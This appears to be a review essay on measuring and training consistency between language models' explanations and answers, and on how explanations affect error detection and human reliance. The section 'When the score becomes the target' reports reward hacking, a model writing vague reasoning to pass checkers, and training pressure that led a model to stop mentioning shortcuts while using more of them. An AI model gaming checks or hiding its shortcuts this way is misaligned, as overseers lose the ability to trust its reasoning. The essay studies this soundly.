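| ACRE | 71.5% | 87.5% | 65.6% | 82.8% | 74.6% |

On MathVista, GRPO raised accuracy and lowered judged agreement. On MMVU, it slightly lowered both, although average accuracy across three video benchmarks rose from 61.1% to 61.5%. Human experts who checked 50 responses per benchmark also found less agreement after GRPO, but only by three responses on MathVista and two on MMVU.

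On the shuffling test, by contrast, GRPO improved the results on all three video benchmarks. Before reinforcement learning, the model often ended its reasoning with a letter, such as "the answer is (C)", and apparently repeated that letter even after shuffling had assigned it to a different option. On one benchmark it kept its original choice only 5.9% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. A low score on this test can therefore mean that the model follows its written reasoning too literally rather than ignoring it.

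ACRE adds a second reward to the usual one for a correct original answer:

| Original answer and answer after shuffling | Additional reward |
|---|---|
| Same option, correct | 1 |
| Different options, one of them correct | 0.9 |
| Same option, wrong | 0.3 |
| Different options, both wrong | 0 |

A correct original answer earns only 0.1 more if the same reasoning still leads to the correct option after the options are shuffled. A wrong original answer earns 0.9 instead of 0 if its reasoning leads to the correct option after the shuffle. So ACRE mainly rewards good reasoning that ended in the wrong letter. Because this reward depends on the true answer, ACRE's effect on accuracy isn't evidence that consistency alone makes a model more accurate.

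Accuracy was higher with ACRE than with GRPO on all five benchmarks, by an average of 2.2 points on videos and 1.5 on maths. Most of the video gain came from MMVU, where accuracy was 4.8 points higher. But Huang and colleagues had compared six reward settings on MMVU and kept the best one. The six settings averaged 64.1%, about 3.3 points higher than GRPO. The setting with the largest reward for repeating a wrong answer (0.5 instead of 0.3) had the lowest accuracy, 62.9%, which was still higher than with GRPO.

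### Consistent and inconsistent answers to law questions

*CLARITY* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) examined the same problem in text-only questions about law and medicine. In a pilot run, the researchers trained a model on questions from China's judicial exam and rewarded only correct answers. Accuracy rose, but so did the share of inconsistent responses, from 7% to 31%.

Their measure is a form of label support. To calculate the reward, a second language model reads the reasoning without the final answer and names the options that the reasoning presents as correct, since some questions have more than one correct option. The response is consistent if these exactly match the options in the final answer. DeepSeek-V3 judged consistency in the evaluation. Its judgements correlated at 0.61 with a human reader's, so a fair number of them may be wrong.

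Lin and colleagues distinguish three types of mismatch:

- Over-exclusion: the reasoning rejects every option, but the answer selects at least one anyway.
- Over-selection: the reasoning accepts several options, but the answer includes only some of them.
- Dissociated answer: the reasoning settles on one option, but the answer gives a different one.

Training on answers alone mostly increased over-selection and dissociated answers, while over-exclusion rose only slightly. Lin and colleagues think the model became less likely to rule out wrong options.

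They also counted how often consistent and inconsistent responses to 2,114 law questions were correct, both after answer-only training and after training with their own method, CLARITY:

| Training | Response | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | Consistent | 951 | 513 | 65% |
| Answer-only | Inconsistent | 285 | 365 | 44% |
| CLARITY | Consistent | 1,150 | 840 | 58% |
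| CLARITY | Inconsistent | 42 | 82 | 34% |

After answer-only training, the model's reasoning was consistent for 76.9% of correct answers but only 58.4% of wrong ones. This is strong evidence that consistency and accuracy can be positively related, because the comparison is between individual decisions by one model on one task, and the sample is too large for chance to plausibly explain the gap.

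Inconsistent responses were also common enough to be useful for finding errors. Checking them would have found 365 of the 878 wrong answers (42%), whereas the same kind of check found only 11% of Llama-4-Scout's errors. Lin and colleagues suggest that the model is less certain on difficult questions. If its reasoning leaves several options open and it then has to choose one, the mismatch between reasoning and answer is a sign of that uncertainty.

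The relation is still only moderate, with a likelihood ratio of 1.32 for a consistent response and an AUROC of 0.59. Rejecting every inconsistent response would discard 285 correct answers along with 365 wrong ones.

After this training, the share of the model's law responses that were correct doubled from 29.3% to 58.5%, while the share that were consistent fell from 92.3% to 69.3%. Within the trained model, however, consistent answers were more likely to be correct than inconsistent ones.

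### What rewarding consistency did to accuracy

CLARITY has two main parts. The first penalises a response if the second model finds a mismatch or can't tell which options the reasoning supports. The second makes the training questions harder by turning the options of easy questions into separate statements and recombining them into new questions. Lin and colleagues tested the parts separately and together:

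| Training | Law: accuracy | Law: consistency | Medicine: accuracy | Medicine: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 58.5% | 69.3% | 63.6% | 81.3% |
| With recombined questions | 56.9% | 75.3% | 65.3% | 89.0% |
| With consistency training | 56.3% | 93.8% | 62.3% | 89.3% |
| With both (CLARITY) | 56.4% | 94.1% | 66.2% | 89.5% |

The abstract reports a 7.5% improvement in "final accuracy", which is the share of responses that are both correct and consistent. That share rose from 51.4% to 58.9% on average. The share of correct answers hardly changed, going from 61.1% to 61.3%. It rose by 2.6 points in medicine and fell by 2.1 in law. Consistency training without the recombined questions lowered accuracy in both subjects, so there is little sign that rewarding consistency made the answers more accurate.

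The responses may have improved in other ways. Experts in law and medicine rated samples from 1 to 5, and the average score for sound reasoning rose from 3.3 to 3.5 with CLARITY. The score for correct use of professional knowledge rose by the same amount. Someone who reads the reasoning to learn from it might value these small gains even if the final answers are no better.

However, consistency became much less useful for finding errors. On the law questions, 42% of wrong answers had inconsistent reasoning after answer-only training, but only 9% did after CLARITY. The number of wrong answers with consistent reasoning rose from 513 to 840, and the AUROC fell from 0.59 to 0.53. Inconsistency was an even stronger sign of a wrong answer after CLARITY, but only 124 responses were inconsistent.

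### Training for attribution agreement

The results so far concern label support, but training can also target attribution agreement. CC-SHAP is too slow for training, so Admoni and colleagues used two faster ways to estimate how much each word matters. LIME blanks out different words in 500 copies of the input and fits a simple formula to the effects. Layer integrated gradients (LIG) measures how sensitive the output is to each word as the input changes step by step from a blank text to the real input.

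Their Post-hoc Self-Consistency Bank covers more than 85,000 decisions and 428,000 explanations by two Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions. For each answer, the model wrote five explanations. Admoni and colleagues then compared the words that mattered for the answer with those that mattered for each explanation, using both cosine similarity and Spearman's rank correlation. These are the average rank correlations for correct and wrong answers, measured with LIME and multiplied by 100:

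| Dataset | Llama 8B, correct | Llama 8B, wrong | Llama 3B, correct | Llama 3B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 18.6 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 12.4 | 13.0 | 19.8 | 19.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 11.5 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 18.4 |
| CODAH | 19.8 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

The largest difference is 1.1 points in favour of the wrong answers. Cosine similarity gave equally small differences in both directions. Admoni and colleagues conclude that this kind of consistency is largely unrelated to correctness.

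The scores of different explanations for the same answer varied far more. On CODAH, the lowest of the 8B model's five explanation scores averaged 7.1 and the highest 32.7. Because all five explanations accompany the same answer, this variation can't be used to tell whether the answer is correct. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, this range implies a standard deviation of about 11 points. A difference of 1.1 points between correct and wrong answers would then give an AUROC of about 0.47, close to chance.

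Unlike the phishing study, this one compares individual decisions, and it involves far more cases. But it covers only two fairly small models and multiple-choice questions, so the results could differ for larger models or other tasks.

Admoni and colleagues then trained the models to prefer the highest-scoring of the five explanations to the lowest-scoring one. They used direct preference optimisation, as Zhao and Daumé did with PEX. These are the results with LIME:

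| Model and dataset | Average agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ECQA | 18.2 → 20.6 | 70.3% → 69.7% |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Easy | 12.0 → 14.9 | 87.7% → 86.8% |
| Llama 3B, ECQA | 22.5 → 24.7 | 67.1% → 66.1% |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Easy | 20.7 → 23.2 | 81.6% → 81.0% |

Attribution agreement rose by two to three points in every case, and accuracy fell slightly. With LIG, accuracy rose slightly in three of the four cases, so the small falls may be due to chance. Better agreement brought no clear gain in accuracy.

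In another experiment, the researchers trained the 8B model to imitate the highest-scoring explanations without showing it the low-scoring ones. Its agreement on ECQA fell from 18.2 to 10.7, while its accuracy rose from 70.3% to 71.5%.

Admoni and colleagues say their preference training improves agreement without reducing accuracy, but the claim is less certain for kinds of questions not used in training. After training on ECQA, the 8B model's agreement on CODAH rose from 19.5 to 21.6, but its accuracy fell from 81.3% to 77.7%. The CODAH test had about 278 questions, so the drop in accuracy amounts to ten more wrong answers and could be chance.

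The gains also depended on how the researchers measured agreement. When they trained the 8B model with LIG and tested it with LIME, its average agreement on ECQA stayed at 17.7. LIME and LIG chose the same best explanation out of five in about 20% of cases, and their top three overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would overlap just as much, though Admoni and colleagues describe this as moderate agreement. A model may therefore learn to write explanations that score higher with one method but not with the other.

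Admoni and colleagues doubt that the models merely exploited quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though they trained the models only for rank correlation. This is weak evidence, since both scores use the same estimates of how much each word matters. If LIME overestimates a word's importance, both scores contain the error.

### When the score becomes the target

A check on a model's explanations is useful when correct answers pass it more often than wrong ones, and training the model to pass the check can remove that difference. Suppose a model's reasoning supports B, but its answer is C. The model could become consistent by changing its answer to B, by arguing for C instead, or by writing reasoning so vague that it contradicts neither answer. All three earn the same reward if the model is rewarded only for consistency, but only the first can correct a wrong answer.

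After CLARITY, 91.1% of the wrong answers to law questions passed, and the likelihood ratio of a consistent response fell from 1.32 to 1.06.

CLARITY normally begins with a short stage that rewards the model for discussing the options one at a time, which makes contradictions easier to detect. When Lin and colleagues skipped this stage, the responses became much shorter and more often discussed the options only in general terms, even on questions that needed detailed analysis.

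A weak checker caused similar problems. Measured against DeepSeek-V3, a model with 7 billion parameters detected 94% of the inconsistencies, while one with 1.5 billion detected 40%. Training with the smaller checker made the reasoning simpler and more superficial. When the researchers replaced the checker with fixed text patterns, the model wrote short responses that matched them, and its accuracy fell by 11.4%.

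Training can also make a model's reasoning less informative if it penalises what the reasoning reveals. For example, a grader might read the reasoning and penalise shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task as intended. The model can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before.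 This suggests that the pressure caused the drop in mentions, although two runs are too few to tell how large the effect would be elsewhere.

The change made reasoning that mentioned no shortcut weaker evidence that a solution was honest. Suppose that 20% of solutions used a shortcut at the start of training, and that the reasoning behind honest solutions never mentioned one. Among solutions whose reasoning mentioned no shortcut, about 3% would have used one. By the end of training, 25.2% of all solutions would use a shortcut, and the share among those whose reasoning mentioned none would be about 11%. Someone who read only the reasoning would see fewer mentions of shortcuts, although shortcuts had become more common.

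## Using explanations to find likely errors

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of random highlights showed that an unfaithful explanation can still help users find errors if it tends to look different when the label is wrong. This could also happen with written explanations. For example, a phishing filter might judge emails only by the sender's domain, then explain each "phishing" label by listing whatever seems suspicious. In a real phishing email, it can list a false link, a deadline and a request for a password. In a legitimate email wrongly flagged for its unfamiliar domain, there is little to list, so the explanation may be only that "the tone is unusual". Both explanations are unfaithful, because the filter never used links or tone, but the vague one suggests that the label may be wrong.

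### The classroom study

In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) trained a program to detect such signs. GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 read transcripts of 63 maths lessons and labelled what the teachers said with one of six "talk moves". For example, "Restating" means repeating a student's words exactly, and "Pressing for Reasoning" means asking students to explain their thinking. The models also gave a short explanation whenever they found a move. The researchers compared the resulting 30,300 labels with explanations to labels from trained maths educators.

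The detector's only input was the explanation. It counted the words, gave more weight to those that appear in few explanations, and used a random forest (a vote among 100 decision trees) to predict whether the label was correct. The researchers trained it on 24,190 explanations and tested it on the other 6,110. According to the published version, no transcript contributed to both sets, which matters because four models labelled the same lessons. The preprint by Ahtisham and colleagues reports the same results but doesn't mention this precaution.

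The detector had a precision of 0.807, a recall of 0.854, an F1 score of 0.83 and an accuracy of 81.1%. These figures mean little without the share of labels that were correct. The study doesn't state it, but it follows from the other numbers:

share correct = (1 − accuracy) / [1 − recall + recall × (1/precision − 1)] = 0.189 / (0.146 + 0.204) = 0.54

The results of the four other detectors they tried also give 54%. A program that accepted every label without reading anything would therefore have an accuracy of 54% and an F1 score of 0.70, so the gain is from 0.70 to 0.83, not from zero. (The calculation assumes that precision and recall refer to correct labels, as the discussion of the results suggests. The abstract describes the same recall as the detection of wrong labels, in which case 46% of labels were correct. The baseline F1 would still be 0.70.)

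The approximate counts for the test set are:

| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Detector accepts | 2,820 | 670 |
| Detector rejects | 480 | 2,140 |

Of the labels the detector accepted, 81% were correct, compared with 54% of all labels. It caught about 76% of the wrong labels and rejected 15% of the correct ones. This is much better than label support did in most of the earlier studies, but the detector learned from many checked examples, and nearly half of the labels were wrong.

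It also can't find moves that the models missed, since they wrote no explanation when they found none.

### Whether the predicted class would do as well

An explanation usually reveals which label it supports. If one label is nearly always wrong, a detector can do well by rejecting every explanation for that label, without learning to tell good explanations from bad ones. The study doesn't report how well the label alone predicts correctness.

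Accepting or rejecting labels based on the predicted class alone would probably not match the detector's 81%, judging by figures in *How well do Large Language Models Recognize Instructional Moves?* (Vanacore and Kizilcec, 2025). Vanacore and Kizilcec tested the same four models, among others, on the same 63 transcripts, with a prompt that didn't ask for explanations. Only 15% to 17% of the "Pressing for Reasoning" labels were correct, so rejecting all of them would be right about 84% of the time. For the other five moves, the best fixed rule (always accept or always reject) would be right at most 75% of the time. To reach 81% overall, at least 60% of all labels would have to be "Pressing for Reasoning", but a rough estimate from their tables is about a quarter.

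A better test holds the class fixed. Ahtisham and colleagues also trained a separate detector for each move, which can't gain anything from knowing the label. The table compares the F1 scores they report with the scores for accepting every label, calculated from Vanacore and Kizilcec's figures:

| Predicted move | Labels correct, by model | F1 if every label is accepted | F1 of the separate detector |
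|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing for Accuracy | 58–65% | 0.73–0.79 | 0.86 |
| Restating | 42–63% | 0.59–0.77 | 0.78 |
| Pressing for Reasoning | 15–17% | 0.26–0.29 | 0.48 |
| Getting Students to Relate to Another's Ideas | 49–58% | 0.66–0.73 | 0.46 |

For the first three moves, the explanation seems to add information beyond the label, though the margin for "Restating" may be tiny. For the fourth, accepting every label would have scored better. The baselines are approximate. Based on Vanacore and Kizilcec's figures, only about 40% of all predicted moves seem to have been correct, well below 54%, so the two sets of labels must differ.

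The F1 score also varied by model, from above 0.85 for GPT-5 and o3 to 0.75 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ahtisham and colleagues suggest that Claude's score is lower because its wrong explanations read more like its correct ones. A lower share of correct labels would also lower the F1 score, but the study doesn't give that share for each model.

### What the wording reveals

Explanations of wrong labels contained about five times as many hedging words, such as "might" and "could", as explanations of correct labels, and twice as many words like "think" and "realize". Causal words such as "because" were rarer, at 0.12 per 100 words compared with 0.18 for correct labels. Contrasting words such as "but" were about equally common in both. Explanations of wrong labels were also longer for most moves.

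These are averages over thousands of explanations, so they are of little use for judging a single one. In 20-word explanations, a rate of 0.18 per 100 words means one causal word in about 28 explanations, and 0.12 means one in about 42. Nearly all explanations contain none, whether the label is right or wrong. The detector also ignored very common English words. Standard lists of such words often include "because" and "could", so these markers may have contributed little to its score.

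The hedges may not express the model's uncertainty either. In an example that the researchers present as leaked uncertainty, Gemini describes the teacher as clarifying that a measurement "might not be the whole volume". The word "might" is part of what the teacher is explaining, not a sign that Gemini was unsure of its label.

More specific words were probably more useful. For "Restating", words like "verbatim" suggested that the label was correct, while words like "clarify" and "rephrase" suggested that it was wrong. One explanation for a wrong "Restating" label included the claim that the teacher repeated something while "changing the words", which contradicts the label's definition. For this label, the detector had in effect learned from examples to check whether the explanation supported the label. What it learned may not carry over to another subject, because "rephrase" would suggest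 a correct label if the label meant rephrasing.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) examined hedging on its own in *Wrong with Confidence*. They gave five open models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one that left out what the question referred to. The models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones, and hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56. Rejecting every hedged answer would discard 17% of the answers but raise accuracy only from 56% to 60%, because the models did not hedge three-quarters of their errors.

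When models say how confident they are, their wording can indicate how likely they are to be correct. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a Qwen model's statements were correct 79.9% of the time when it wrote something like "I am confident", 41.7% with "likely" and 28.3% with "not sure". But 67% of its answers contained no such phrase, and those were correct 58.7% of the time.

Length can account for much of the apparent link between hedging and errors. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe" and "wait" in the maths solutions of a small Qwen3 model. Lower counts predicted correct answers with an AUROC of 0.807, but this fell to 0.474, slightly worse than chance, after a correction for output length. Long solutions contain more of every kind of word, and models write more on problems that are hard for them. In *U-Space* (2026), length alone had an AUROC of 0.686, almost the same as a trained measure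 of uncertainty (0.688). Ahtisham and colleagues measured hedges per 100 words, which allows for length to some extent, but they give no result for a detector that uses only the length of the explanation.

### Cheaper signals on the same data

Before adopting a detector that reads explanations, a user should know how well simpler signals work. The main ones are the probability the model assigns to the words in its answer, the confidence it states, and agreement among repeated answers. Studies that compare these signals on the same questions disagree about which works best.

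*The First Token Knows* (2026) tested three small models on factual questions. A confidence score based on the first word of the answer had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for agreement in meaning among several answers and 0.700 for stated confidence. For classification, by contrast, *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) found that stated confidence had an AUROC 3.8 points higher than word probabilities, using Qwen3-32B on four datasets. But stated confidence did about a point worse on average accuracy as the model rejected more cases, probably because most of its scores fell on a few values. Combining the stated number with the probabilities of its digits solved this problem and did better than either signal alone.

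Stronger models can be good at judging their own answers to easy questions. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for Claude Sonnet. Asking the model afterwards how likely its answer was to be true gave 0.920 and 0.959, so the better method depended on the model. The test had only 99 questions, and DeepSeek got nine wrong. On 50 very hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found much weaker signals for GPT-4.1 mini. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, while stated confidence was best for deciding which answers to keep. With so few questions, both differences could be due to chance.

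According to *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), in models that reason before answering, stated confidence tracked the model's later decision to answer or abstain more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right.

Few studies compare any of these signals with one based on reading the explanation. The closest comparison is in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026), which derived a confidence score from a second pass over the model's full reasoning. On science questions, confidence stated along with the answer did better, with an AUROC of up to 0.772. Ye and Durrett's calibrator and Becker and Soatto's confidence from stable explanations brought mostly modest gains. The classroom study doesn't compare its detector with any of the signals that need less computation.

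### Measuring what the explanation adds

Two signals that each predict accuracy may contain the same information. For example, a hedge in the explanation and low stated confidence will often occur together because both reflect a hard case. Multiplying their likelihood ratios would then overstate the risk of an error, because multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent among correct labels and among wrong ones.

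The direct test of whether explanations help find errors is to train one detector on easily obtained signals (predicted class, length, word probability and stated confidence) and a second on the same signals plus the explanation. If the second isn't better at finding errors in new cases, the explanation adds nothing for this purpose, even if it has a high AUROC by itself.

Testing on new cases is essential. Althoubi's combination of six signals, including hedging and length, beat plain answer agreement by 0.012 in AUROC across all five benchmarks, but it scored 0.0003 lower than answer agreement on the four benchmarks that weren't used in training.

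Combining signals can work if they add new information. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026) tested error detection on fields extracted from documents. A threshold of 0.5 on word probability, stated confidence or answer agreement accepted nearly every extraction. A detector trained on 40 features had an area under the risk-coverage curve of 0.076, compared with 0.138 for answer agreement. This area measures average error as the system accepts more cases, so lower is better. Most extraction errors came from the documents, and the text-recognition software's confidence measures that cause directly. An explanation written by the same model doesn't add outside information of this kind.

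### Validating a check

Any consistency check needs to be tested on the kind of decisions it will be used for. The test begins with a random sample of real decisions and their true labels. The people who label the sample shouldn't see the model's explanations, because the explanations might sway their judgment.

Suppose the sample has 1,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. The check flags 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones:

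| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 760 | 120 | 880 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Of the 120 flagged decisions, 80 are wrong, whereas a random selection of 120 would contain about 24 errors, so the flagged decisions are worth reviewing. Accuracy among the 880 decisions that pass is 86.4%, compared with 80% overall, but they still include 120 errors.

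A larger sample, especially one with more wrong decisions, gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. When 80 of 200 errors are caught, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 34% to 47%, compared with 22% to 61% when 8 of 20 are caught.

The table should also be split by model and by predicted class. Pooling models can reverse a relation that holds within each of them, as in the earlier CC-SHAP example. If classes are pooled, a check can look useful when it merely rejects one label. In the classroom data, rejecting every "Pressing for Reasoning" label would catch many errors but would not help decide which of those labels to keep.

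If the check gives a score, the user must choose a threshold. Coverage is the share of decisions that the system accepts at that threshold, and selective accuracy is the share of accepted decisions that are right. (Many studies report selective risk instead, which is 1 minus selective accuracy.) Continuing the example with two invented stricter thresholds gives a coverage-accuracy curve:

| Wrong decisions flagged | Right decisions flagged | Coverage | Accuracy of accepted decisions | Errors accepted |
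|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 80.0% | 200 |
| 40% | 5% | 88% | 86.4% | 120 |
| 60% | 20% | 72% | 88.9% | 80 |
| 80% | 50% | 44% | 90.9% | 40 |

The first 120 reviews catch 80 errors, while the last 280 catch only 40. If a user needs 95% accuracy, none of these thresholds is good enough.

How many decisions to review depends on the costs of reviews and errors. If reviewers always find the right answer, reviewing a group of decisions is worthwhile when its error rate is higher than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. With the first threshold, the error rate is 67% among flagged decisions and 13.6% among the others. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, it is best to review only the flagged decisions. If it costs a tenth as much, reviewing every decision is cheaper, so the check saves nothing.

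Some scores leave little choice of threshold. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found AUROC values of 0.527 to 0.683 for stated confidence, but 87% to 97% of the responses gave the maximum. A user could set aside the few answers with lower confidence but could not use the scores to choose among the rest. When a threshold can be chosen, one that looks good on one sample will usually look worse on the next, so the final figures should come from decisions that were not used to choose it.

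### When the model or the data change

A threshold that works for one model may fail for another. Althoubi trained a combined confidence score on Gemma models and applied it to Olmo models. The score still ranked answers fairly well, but its confidence differed from actual accuracy by an average of 0.343, compared with 0.097 for a score trained on Olmo.

Suppose the check in the example runs on new data, where 200 of 1,000 decisions are again wrong, but it flags only 10% of the wrong ones. A drop like this is realistic, since training for consistency had a similar effect on the law questions described earlier. The check still flags 5% of the right decisions, so it flags 20 wrong and 40 right ones. Of the 940 that pass, 760 are right, or 80.9%. Since 80% of all the decisions are right, passing the check is almost no evidence that a decision is right.

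A reviewer who sees only flagged cases can't tell whether the check has stopped working or the model has improved. Here, the number of flags falls from 120 to 60, and the share of them that are errors falls from two-thirds to one-third. A much better model would produce nearly the same figures even if the check worked as before. If only 50 of 1,000 decisions were wrong, the check would flag 20 of those and about 48 right ones.

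The two cases differ in their unflagged decisions, which nobody reviews. About 19% of these are wrong in the first case and about 3% in the second, so a random sample of 100 is enough to tell the cases apart. Users should therefore keep labelling a small random sample of unflagged decisions, and repeat the full test whenever they change the model, the prompt or the source of the data.

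## How people judge decisions from their explanations

The review cost calculation assumed that reviewers always find the right answer. Real reviewers make mistakes, and they often read the model's explanation before deciding. The explanation may help them tell right decisions from wrong ones, or it may only make them more willing to agree with the model.

### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting a model's output when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong. Measuring it requires both the share of correct outputs that reviewers accept and the share of wrong outputs that they accept. The overall rate of agreement is not enough, as this invented example shows. Reviewers judge 100 phishing labels, 50 correct and 50 wrong, either without an explanation or with one of three kinds of explanation.

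| Reviewers see | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | All labels accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 30 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| Explanation A | 45 | 25 | 70 | 70 |
| Explanation B | 40 | 30 | 70 | 60 |
| Explanation C | 35 | 35 | 70 | 50 |

Each of the three explanations raises agreement from 50 labels to 70. With A, 15 of the 20 additional labels are right, so the reviewers make better judgements. With B, only 10 are right, so their judgements don't improve. With C, only 5 are right, and the reviewers do no better than chance.

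A reviewer's verdict is a pass-or-fail check, so applying the earlier formula to these two shares gives an AUROC of 0.60 for the label alone and 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 for the three explanations. The number of correct judgements also depends on how often the model is right. If 90 of the 100 labels were right and reviewers accepted the same shares, explanation B would raise the number of correct judgements from 60 to 76 without making reviewers better at spotting errors, and accepting every label would give 90.

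### More agreement with right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong. Each answer came with a one-paragraph explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The researchers generated the explanations by asking ChatGPT why an answer was correct, even when it was wrong.

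When an answer had no sources, adding an explanation raised participants' agreement with right answers from 67% to 78% and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. Agreement with wrong answers was high because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each answer was justified. Explained answers averaged 5.52 when right and 5.51 when wrong.

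Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) compared several kinds of explanation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They showed high-school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants could follow the problems but mostly could not solve them. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers.

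In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked answers to maths and reading questions. All saw the model's reasoning, and some also saw highlights on the facts that the reasoning took from the question. The table shows how often participants in the three experiments accepted right and wrong answers, and the AUROC calculated from those figures.

| What was added | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | AUROC |
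|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues: explanation | 67% → 78% | 78% → 83% | 0.45 → 0.48 |
| Palod and colleagues: argument for the answer | 60% → 74% | 54% → 58% | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Palod and colleagues: full reasoning | 60% → 75% | 54% → 54% | 0.53 → 0.61 |
| Palod and colleagues: summary of the reasoning | 60% → 66% | 54% → 51% | 0.53 → 0.58 |
| Palod and colleagues: arguments for and against | 60% → 68% | 54% → 47% | 0.53 → 0.60 |
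| *HoT*: highlighted facts | 79% → 84% | 28% → 45% | 0.76 → 0.70 |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the model's full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and left their acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. These figures are milder than the study's conclusion that reasoning and one-sided arguments are persuasive but not informative. The two-sided explanation raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. The summary of the reasoning did too, by smaller amounts, although Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided explanation as the only one that did. The fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47% is only a promising sign, because with about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. An earlier study, *Large Language Models Help Humans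 Verify Truthfulness* (2023), also found that arguments on both sides reduced reliance on wrong explanations, though people given these arguments did not do significantly better than people who used a search engine.

The highlights in *HoT* are the clearest case of harm. They cut the average checking time from 62 to 47 seconds, but participants accepted many more wrong answers. Participants' accuracy rose by 5.7 points when the model's answer was right and fell by 17.4 points when it was wrong, so the highlights would improve judgements overall only if the model were right more than about 75% of the time.

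The best result for explanations comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty people in four groups answered logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with the help of ChatGPT-5. The researchers chose the questions so that ChatGPT-5 answered 60% of them correctly.

| Participants saw the model's answer and | Agreed when the model was right | Found the right answer when the model was wrong | Overall accuracy |
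|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| its explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| its probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with the model's own explanations did better than the model alone. The gain in accuracy was statistically significant. The gain in correcting errors may also have been, but the paper gives exactly the same test statistic for both, which may be a copying mistake.

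The same kind of explanation did not help on visual puzzles. Participants corrected 16% of the model's errors when they saw explanations and 38% when they saw probabilities, although this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. One likely reason is that explanations of visual puzzles are harder to check. An LSAT question contains everything a reader needs to test an argument about it, but to test an explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader has to match each phrase to a pattern in the picture, which is nearly as hard as solving the puzzle.

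### True details in support of wrong advice

In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) measured the quality of an AI system's explanations separately from the correctness of its advice. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from the system, which was right 70% of the time. The advice came alone, with a written explanation, with a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the system, or with both. Three radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

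Across all cases, no format was significantly better than another. But when the advice was wrong, participants with only a written explanation were 7.3 percentage points less accurate than those who also had the heat map, and 6.2 points less accurate than those with only the heat map.

Written explanations misled participants most when the explanations were largely correct. Participants were then 10.1 points more likely to agree with wrong advice than if they had seen no explanation. In one case, the system wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs, and the radiologists rated its explanation highly. A doctor who checked the description against the image would have found most of it accurate, but the same findings can fit more than one diagnosis.

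Wrong advice usually came with less accurate explanations, so checking the facts was still worthwhile for anyone able to do it. Participants made better use of this pattern when they had a heat map as well as text. When the explanation was accurate and the advice right, or the explanation inaccurate and the advice wrong, they were 7.1 points more accurate with both formats than with text alone. Perhaps the heat map helped them check the text by showing whether the system's advice was based on the part of the lung that the text described.

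*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) describes an experiment on architectural styles in which incorrect written explanations lowered people's accuracy both while they worked with the AI system and later, when they worked alone.

### Length, fluency and tone

Readers of explanations often become more confident without becoming more accurate. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), people read explanations by GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. Their estimates separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' own probabilities, which participants didn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models are old, but the comparison is still relevant to anyone who shows users an explanation in place of a confidence score.

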